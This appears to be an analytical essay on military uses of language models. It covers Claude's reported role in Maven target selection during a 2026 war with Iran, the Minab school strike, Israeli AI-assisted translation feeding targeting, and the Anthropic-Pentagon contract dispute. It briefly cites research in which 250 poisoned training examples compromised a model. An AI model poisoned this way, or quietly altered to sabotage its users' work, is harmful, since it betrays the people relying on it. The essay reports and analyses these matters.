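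Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours of the 72-hour cycle, so software that eliminated this stage would shorten the cycle by at most a third. Commanders have a faster procedure for urgent targets, but they keep only a few aircraft on alert for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no Air Force tool that appears to manage the whole cycle, and they describe such a tool as a future opportunity. They acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know, so Central Command may have gone further in Iran than the manuals suggest.

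### What was Claude's part?

The most detailed claim about Claude comes from the Washington Post. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), The News International's partial reprint of the Post's report, cites three people familiar with the system. Two of them said that Claude and Maven together had come into daily use across most of the military over the previous year. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes the central passage, in which two of the people said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets before the strikes. A defence official told MIT Technology Review how a language model could rank a list of targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, gives another detailed description.

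| Account | Claude's role | What the source could know |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's sources | With Maven, it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance | They know the system and may have used it, but they describe Maven and Claude as one tool |
| Defense One | An add-on that links other modules and makes them easier to use, without directly recommending targets | It relies on Joshi and on the public history of Maven, not on access to the system |
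| CSIS | It answers questions, finds patterns across detections and helps develop courses of action | It draws on unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's interviews, which show what the tools can do more than what staff did in Iran |
| Klare | With Maven, it lets commanders produce target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance | He uses officials' speeches and press reports, but names no source for this point |
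| MIT Technology Review's official | A language model could put a list of targets in order | The official may know the Pentagon's practice, but described a possible use |

Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as recommending a target. Suppose a planner asks for all missile batteries within range of a port, with the most dangerous first. Claude could turn the request into a database search, get the matching entries and their coordinates from older software, and present them as a ranked list. The planner could reasonably say that the system had suggested and ranked targets, and an engineer could just as accurately call Claude an interface. The important detail is how the list is ordered. If a fixed formula scores the targets, Claude is only passing on the result, but if Claude judges from intelligence reports which battery is more dangerous, it is making a military judgment. The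 public accounts don't settle which of these happened.

Defense One's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. It points out that Maven could fuse data and assess damage before language models existed, which shows that Maven can work without Claude but not that staff used it that way in 2026. CSIS also describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which an agent takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. This company demonstration shows that the software allows a language model to make recommendations, but it isn't evidence of how the software was used in the war.

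Other reporting places Claude close to target selection. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal list of Claude's uses that includes intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles. Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to operations against Iran, according to Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* (2026). The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg may have relied on some of the same sources. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, wrote in the first week of the war that the details of Claude's use were not public. It inferred from earlier deployments that Claude was running in Maven.

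The Pentagon had difficulty replacing Claude after its contract dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said this was because connecting any model to classified systems takes a lot of work, and the Pentagon had done that work with only one AI company. If he is right, the difficulty does not show that Claude itself was indispensable.

Claude probably helped staff choose targets, at least by finding, sorting and summarising candidates that other software and people had put into the system. Much less evidence supports the claim that it decided which places were worth striking.

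### Testing the numbers

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fresh Air, an American radio programme, gives the same figure for American and Israeli strikes together, and says it is nearly double the scale of the invasion's opening. If American forces could hit more than 500 targets in a day in 2003, the limit before Maven was not 100. CSIS may mean the speed at which a staff can prepare new targets, which could have risen much more than the number of strikes, but it doesn't give the baseline.

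The average of about 340 targets a day over the first 38 days hides a steady decline. Central Command had already hit 5,500 of the eventual 13,000 by 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Just over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| The next 11 days, to 11 March | About 4,500 | About 410 |
| The remaining 26 days | About 7,500 | About 290 |

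The decline in the campaign's pace fits a common pattern. An air force normally begins with targets it has spent years preparing, and then has to find new ones, rest its crews and conserve its munitions. Commanders may also have chosen to slow down. If the speed of the software had been the main limit, the pace should have held steady or risen as staff became more practised.

The best-known figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. CSIS traces the comparison to a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022. Either way, the comparison is between an exercise and a war. An Army corps also mainly aims artillery and missiles, which is simpler than planning an air campaign. The corps had been practising with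 Maven since August 2020, when its first test went rather badly, so part of the gain must come from years of reorganising work around the software.

Palantir announced Claude's arrival on classified networks only in November 2024, so Claude can't be the reason for a result from 2022, or for the results of most later exercises. Palantir's platform offered other AI models earlier, and a language model may have helped in some of the exercises. But the best evidence that Maven saves labour is mostly evidence for computer vision, shared data and practice.

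Only one public estimate is meant to isolate the effect of language models. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster than before Maven. CSIS repeats the claim without saying what the official measured. The official may have measured the time needed to prepare one target or the number of targets a team can prepare in a day, or may have made an informed guess. Preparing targets fifty times faster could still only double the number of strikes, because each strike needs an aircraft or a missile.

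These figures don't show what would have happened without Claude. Central Command had years to collect targets in Iran, enough control of the air to keep striking for weeks, and a large stock of expensive munitions. It also had the help of Israel, which had struck 3,400 targets by 11 March. People familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that Israeli forces used Maven too. Comparing the two air forces would not isolate Claude's effect even if Israel's version of Maven had no language model, because they differ too much in size and in distance from Iran.

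Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, said in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that strikes on Iran at this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He was speaking in the first days of the war, about AI in general.

The Pentagon could get a better answer fairly cheaply by giving two trained teams the same exercise, switching off the language model for one of them, and comparing how quickly and accurately they work. It may have done this in secret, but it has also cut its capacity for such tests. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing.

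### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher, including 182 from Iranian state media.

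The error began years before the war. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) described satellite images showing a painted sports field, new public entrances, and walls in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received them. An analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the note.

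Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the Iran school strike, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But in September Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

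*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives the fullest summary of Bloomberg's investigation, though its headline goes further than the findings. According to this summary, the analyst had entered the 2019 correction in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken one person about a week of nonstop work.

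The accounts from March and September conflict less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and Maven then carried the label into a list that other people trusted. Neither EconoTimes nor Erfan reports a finding that Claude in particular made a mistake. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That was his own assessment, but Bloomberg's account also describes a human decision that Maven informed.

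It is less clear whether speed caused the disaster. Defense One argues that Central Command was acquiring targets faster than it could verify them. Erfan's summary supports this, reporting that staff using Maven spent minutes on target lists that had once taken hours. But the false label had been in the database for years, and a slower staff might have trusted it too. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, long before Maven. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He says AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster, and that checking the results afterwards matters most.

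More automation might also have helped. Language models and vision models can compare an old record with a later note and recent images if they have access to all three. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people have missed. It is unknown how well this function works, and it can't find a correction stored in a system Maven can't access.

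The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 26 November. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

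### Did the speed achieve anything?

The case for Maven's speed is that it disabled Iranian forces faster than they could recover. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let American leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". The opening attack did heavy damage, and Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House says that American forces hit more than 2,000 command targets and 1,500 air defence targets in 38 days. These figures are evidence of a powerful air campaign, but they don't show how many of the targets mattered or how quickly Iran replaced what it lost.

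The United States had not won the war nearly nine months after it began. O'Connor reported in late November that Khamenei's son was leading Iran, Iranian forces were still attacking American bases and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. According to Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Faster targeting is of little use once a commander has struck nearly everything on the list without forcing the enemy to give in.

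Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Joshi makes a similar criticism in Defense One, describing "operational excellence" with no causal mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war. This is a fault in strategy more than in software. American forces also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Nobody can know whether the Iran war would have gone worse without Maven, but the outcome counts against the claim that faster targeting is enough to win a war, even against a much weaker opponent.

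Stanley praised Maven, but in September he also asked whether American supply chains could support strikes at that pace for months or years, Harper reports. He said the Pentagon was already very good at tactical uses of AI but weak at connecting supply data all the way back to manufacturers. He said his job was now to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days.

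## Where does support work end and targeting begin?

Whether a model's work counts as support or targeting depends on how people use its output. An analyst may file a model's translation of a phone call and take no further action, or use it to add someone to a list of people to strike.

### From weapons to email

Wood and colleagues divide military AI into four broad groups: autonomous weapons, decision support, process optimisation and military bureaucracy. They split decision support further into software that nominates targets and software that processes intelligence.

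| Type of system | Example | A typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside a piloted one | One person has to supervise too many machines in a fast fight |
| Target nomination | Israel's Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which picks out buildings | People hand over the decision about whom to kill |
| Intelligence processing | Primer's software for intercepted Russian radio | It misunderstands a local expression |
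| Process optimisation | PANDA, the US Air Force's maintenance software | Such software learns too little from aircraft that crash, because the crash often destroys the data |
| Bureaucracy | Ask Sage, and iFinder in the German armed forces | It invents a fact or changes a legal term |

Their main argument is that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Clearview AI sells face recognition, which may be biased by how people look. Primer's software picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. It doesn't process faces, so that kind of bias hardly arises. But it could flag a harmless phrase in a dialect it was poorly trained on, and fixing one of these problems wouldn't fix the other.

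The argument is less convincing for language models, because an armed force can use the same model for several of these jobs. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned training examples compromised a model. Such a flaw would affect both the personnel office and the intelligence cell if they used that model, though the consequences would differ. Wood and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote, observing that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make exactly the same mistake and differ only in the importance of their output.

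Bureaucratic errors can also reach the battlefield. If a model shortens a policy document and replaces a legal term with an everyday synonym, staff who follow the new wording may break the law without knowing it. Wood and colleagues think context usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is acceptable, but they leave it out of their taxonomy to keep the paper to a manageable length. Their categories therefore help a reader work out which faults to look for in a tool, but not whether a particular translation was support or targeting.

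### A translated phone call

The best-documented example comes from Israel. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports an Associated Press investigation based on internal company data and interviews with Israeli officers. By March 2024, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023, although the journalists didn't give the earlier level, which may have been very low. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It also made heavy use of transcription and translation tools, some of which may have been specialised software rather than language models like those behind ChatGPT.

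An Israeli intelligence officer described how the work fits together:

1. The military uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages that it has gathered through mass surveillance.
2. Software transcribes and translates them.
3. An officer searches the text, for instance to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or people giving each other directions.
4. Staff check the results against the military's own targeting systems, which can help to pinpoint a location.

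A law firm might do the first three steps with a box of foreign documents, but the fourth connects the work to air strikes. Lavender, one of the in-house systems, scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, using evidence that includes intercepted calls, an officer told the Associated Press. A human or machine translation can therefore raise someone's score even if it wasn't made for Lavender.

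The officer also described two mistakes he had caught. The Arabic word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher is the same as the word for "payment". The software mistranslated it, and the person checking the translation missed the error at first, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer noticed only because he happened to be there. In the other case, several people's files contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was a school exam list with at least 1,000 names, and the system had flagged the students as possible militants. The officer said the files held no other incriminating evidence.

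Both stories show how easily a clerical error can become a targeting error. But they come from one anonymous man, who says he stopped both errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes kill people. The Israeli military says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call that it uses to identify a target, and that its AI tools produce more targets without reducing accuracy. But a person was already checking the translation in the "payment" case, and the check nearly failed.

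Officials can also use the distinction to avoid a question. In November 2023 an Israeli air strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. A military spokesperson denied that AI systems played a part during the strike itself, but wouldn't say whether AI had helped to select the target. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped pinpoint all targets over the previous three years, and that the error could have happened at any point. Both statements can be true, because the denial covered only the strike and not the steps that led to it.

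### What the supplier could see

Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza. In the same statement, it confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with language translation. It added that armed forces typically use their own software, or a defence contractor's, for surveillance and operations. By that reasoning, supplying a translation tool isn't targeting, whatever the customer does with the translations.

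Microsoft also admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies ran. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the company did this because it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he made no finding about targeting.

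The reviewers read financial statements, internal documents and emails, but not the customer's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company couldn't access. Someone who can't read a translated call can't find out whether it led to a strike, so the finding of "no evidence" in May was likely either way. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the outside lawyers' factual findings did not change after September. It still lists language translation among the company's services to the ministry.

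The cut-off may have had little practical effect. An Israeli security official said it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Microsoft declined to say how it would stop the unit from moving its work to one of the military's hundreds of other subscriptions. The official had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but storage and translation are fairly easy to buy elsewhere.

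### Maven moves the other way

In Israel, office software became part of targeting, while the Pentagon is moving office work onto Maven, a platform it built for intelligence and targeting. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief estimates Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. According to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, it now handles data on logistics, supply chains, budgets and force readiness. CSIS notes that Maven already did some clerical work, such as tracking requests to share intelligence with allies.

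The Marine Corps has gone furthest in opening Maven to ordinary users. Since 1 October 2026, Marines at any level of command have been able to get accounts on any network they have permission to use, from unclassified to top secret (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The previous licence covered only selected commands, and only on the secret network. The new one includes the reserves, and about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

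Some of that use is routine. Marines used to file situation reports, the regular updates units send to headquarters, manually, and now they use a Maven application. The Corps introduced an AI reporting tool called ODIN on the platform in June (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Officials also say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations. That is about 60 pages for each of its 100,000 users, so processing text is now a large part of the platform's work.

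A Maven account is therefore an imperfect sign of combat use, and it is becoming less reliable. The number of accounts will probably jump after October 2026, even if the number of Marines working on targets does not increase.

Moving supply records onto Maven can draw clerks into targeting as well as dilute the figures. Maven's weapon recommendations depend partly on stockpiles, so a clerk who enters the wrong number of missiles for a depot could change which weapon it recommends for a strike without ever seeing a target list.

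Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies, is also hard to classify. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts worked next to the command's operators during the war with Iran and prototyped dozens of apps. The command was supporting a war in progress, so calling the work administrative would understate its importance, but calling it combat use would suggest that the apps helped to choose targets.

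### Four ways to classify a use

An observer could classify a use by the task the model performs, the network it runs on, the user's unit, or the number of human decisions between the model's output and a strike. These criteria give different results even for three simple examples.

| Rule | Personnel evaluation | Translated intercept | Ranked target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Administrative, because the model drafts a document | Operational support, because the model translates | Combat, because the model ranks targets |
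| Network | Administrative on an unclassified network, combat on a secret one | Combat on a secret network, administrative on a commercial cloud | Combat |
| User's unit | Administrative in a pay office, combat in an airborne division | Operational support in an intelligence unit, combat in a targeting cell | Combat in a targeting cell |
| Human decisions before a strike | Administrative, because no strike follows from it | Support if several people check it, close to combat if it goes straight into a targeting file | Combat, because perhaps one or two decisions remain |

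Sorting uses by network is the weakest rule, although often the easiest to apply, since officials usually announce which networks a model will run on. It makes every evaluation that Central Command's staff write on their secret network look like combat use. It can also make combat use look like support work, since some of the Israeli data that Microsoft's reviewers examined was in commercial storage in the Netherlands.

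Knowing which unit uses a model is more helpful when the unit is small and specialised. The Israeli military had at least 635 Microsoft subscriptions, listed under particular divisions, units, bases or code words. Some named Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. That name is informative because the unit does a fairly narrow range of work. The name of an airborne division is much less informative because the division also includes clerks and mechanics. Outsiders usually hear about the large formations.

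Sorting by task gives sensible answers for all three examples and requires only a description of what the model does. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) sorts uses roughly this way. Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft's Copilot how armed forces could use language models, assessed its answers, and grouped the uses into summarising, generating new material, analysis and prediction, and surveillance. They concluded that summarising and generating text were the most directly usable. But their summarising group covers both training manuals and intelligence briefings, which shows the weakness of sorting by task. A translated call is classified the same way whether an analyst discards it or it leads to a man being killed.

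The rule also depends on how the observer describes the task. Ordering a list is the same operation whether the list contains missile batteries or candidates for promotion. The observer can describe it as "ranking targets" only if they know what is on the list, which is seldom clear from a contract.

### Counting decisions, and checking that they are real

The fourth rule is the least misleading because it tracks how the output is used. It distinguishes the two translated calls, which the other rules may treat as the same. It also explains why the exam list was dangerous, because an ordinary school document had entered a targeting file when few people were left who might question it.

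Counting approvals can overstate human control, though. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that people under the time pressure of war often approve whatever the AI has decided. She objects to treating such systems as safe because a human can correct them. If she is right, an official diagram may show five approvals in a process that has no real check. The Israeli accounts partly support her. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the Associated Press that up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve one air strike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week with AI. He didn't say how many people review strikes now, so the time spent on each is unknown. He also warned that some reviewers may be lazy and others afraid to contradict the machine.

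A count of human checks should include only the people who could catch the error. In a hypothetical example, software mistranslates 1,000 calls, and a reviewer who listens to the recording catches 80 percent of the mistakes. If three reviewers listen independently, 8 mistakes survive (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one listens and the other two read only a smooth but wrong translation, about 200 survive, even though both processes have three human decisions. The situation is realistic, because Israeli officers said that listening to the original audio, or even looking at a translated transcript, takes an extra step.

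The rule also measures nothing but distance from a strike. That is the right measure for deciding who is responsible for a death, but it leaves out too much for assessing combat power. Ammunition resupply, for example, would score as remote from combat, although no force can fight for long without it.

To apply the rule properly, an observer has to know where the output goes next, who reviews it, whether they see the original evidence, and how long they have. The most revealing figure would be how often reviewers reject the software's output. If a reviewer accepts a thousand translations in a row, either the software is very accurate or the reviewer isn't checking. An armed force could find out which by slipping in some translations it knows are wrong.

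Outsiders almost never get this information, and in the Israeli case the supplier didn't have it either. The best substitute is to look at both what the model is used for and which unit uses it. Translation alone doesn't reveal the purpose, and neither does a contract with a defence ministry. Heavy use of translation during a war by a unit that intercepts phone calls is fairly good evidence that the output is used in operations, though it doesn't show how many of the calls led to strikes.

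## Does administrative use lead to combat use?

The dates of adoption don't fit well with the idea that armies try language models in the office before taking them to the battlefield. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks before the Pentagon approved it for sensitive unclassified work. OpenAI's and xAI's models seem to have reached Maven, the targeting platform, before staff could use them on GenAI.mil, the office portal. Google's Gemini did start in the office, but nobody has publicly reported its use in combat. The dates better fit a looser claim, that once the Pentagon has bought a general model for one kind of work, it soon wants it for other kinds too.

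### How office use could spread

One route from administrative to combat use is the contract, because officials can add new work to an existing agreement. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under the July 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from "warfighting" to logistics, and the prototypes became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. But the contracts covered warfighting five months before the GenAI.mil portal opened, so use of the portal can't have been the reason they included it.

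Staff also carry skills from job to job. An official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said team members may not bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning". Someone who learns to question a chatbot's answers in a budget office may later do the same in an operations centre. But the skill only partly transfers because, as Scientific American points out, every model fails in its own way. People who have spent months learning Claude's weaknesses must start again with its replacement.

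Administrative use could also lead to combat use through data, because a language model can use only the records it can open. When a depot turns its paper inventory into searchable files so that an assistant can write the weekly report, it also makes those files usable for planning strikes. The Marines have brought the two uses closer by filing routine reports on Maven, which is also used for targeting. This route is plausible, but nobody has published a case in which records prepared for office software later shaped a targeting decision.

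Vetting for harmless work might also make officials readier to trust a company with secrets, but models evidently don't have to be approved for office work first to get clearance for secret work. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by Impact Level, with levels 4 and 5 covering controlled unclassified information and level 6 covering secret data. Claude received approval for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but Palantir had announced seven months earlier that it was taking Claude to classified networks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only after months of security testing. By then, it was probably already on Maven.

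Finally, companies may loosen their terms of use. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes came before GenAI.mil existed, so sales through the portal can't explain them, though the hope of winning defence business might. Anthropic's experience fits this mechanism better, because the Pentagon demanded wider terms while they were discussing the office portal.

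### Four companies, in order

| Company | First defence deal | First unclassified office use | First classified access | First reported combat use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2024, through Palantir | Approval in June 2025, but never on GenAI.mil | November 2024, through Palantir | January 2026, in the raid on Venezuela |
| OpenAI | December 2024 with Anduril, June 2025 with the Pentagon | August 2026, on GenAI.mil | February 2026 agreement | On Maven by September 2026, with no strike publicly linked to it |
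| Google | 2017 for image recognition, July 2025 for language models | December 2025, on GenAI.mil | Agreement by May 2026 | None for Gemini |
| xAI | July 2025 | August 2026, on GenAI.mil | Agreement by May 2026 | On Maven by September 2026, with no strike publicly linked to it |

These are the dates of public announcements and reports, so the real order may differ. Some staff may have had access to commercial models earlier through resellers such as Ask Sage. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies.

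Anthropic's case almost reverses the order, since the Pentagon used Claude in connection with military operations before the model was approved for unclassified work. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes an appeals court order that dates the Pentagon's use of Claude "in connection with various military operations" to 2024 but does not describe the operations. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The unclassified approval, the direct contract and an agreement to supply all three branches of government followed that summer.

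The first operation that journalists linked to Claude was the capture of Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that American forces used the model through Palantir. No public account explains what Claude did. It may have summarised intelligence weeks beforehand or helped people during the raid, so Claude's task may not count as combat use even though the raid was a combat operation.

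In December 2024, before doing any work in the Pentagon's offices, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defending troops against drones, its first known deal with a weapons company. When the Pentagon gave OpenAI a $200 million contract in June 2025, the official announcement covered "warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI stressed health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing programmes, and cyber defence. Their emphasis differed again when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, quotes an OpenAI vice president on making "unclassified work" more efficient and a Pentagon release on "warfighter needs". Both descriptions can be accurate because the product does both jobs, so a company's wording mainly shows which one it prefers to advertise.

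OpenAI's models had also reached an army's intelligence work before any of this, through the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud.

Google started on the combat side with Project Maven, which it left in 2018. Its return with Gemini is the only one of the four histories in which the military used a language model for office work first and on classified networks later. xAI, now part of SpaceX, went from its first contract to Maven in little more than a year.

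The evidence that ChatGPT and Grok reached Maven comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", and that users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. ChatGPT and Grok had opened on GenAI.mil only ten days before he spoke. Michael had led the change and had reason to praise it, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing the replacements in June. Even if he exaggerated how long ago the move happened, the models were probably used in Maven before they opened on GenAI.mil. Maven also carries routine reports, so his remarks don't establish that either model helped to choose a target.

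### The dispute over Claude

The dispute that led to Claude's removal from the Pentagon began in talks about office software. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing GenAI.mil when the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without human control. Hegseth then made an "any lawful use" clause compulsory in the Pentagon's AI contracts in his strategy of 9 January 2026.

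The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. After the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael said on a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2026), that he had imagined a guardrail activating during the next raid and leaving "our people at risk". He also said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it needed an exception.

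Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that legislators had written surveillance law without AI in mind. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract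 draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

The war with Iran began on 28 February, so American forces were relying on Claude in combat while officials planned to remove it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

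Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Both sides agreed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings users can't inspect.

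On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, by two votes to one, on the label under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because a company that can't alter a delivered model still trains the next one, although Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so her ruling doesn't oblige it to take Claude back.

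On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What each side was willing to lose

The Pentagon put a high value on keeping its options open beyond administration. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have affected a performance review or a report to Congress. Yet the Pentagon gave up Claude on a portal for three million people, and replaced it on classified systems in the middle of a war, rather than accept those limits. Hegseth had called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" in the February meeting, and his threat to compel its supply suggests he thought it would be hard to do without.

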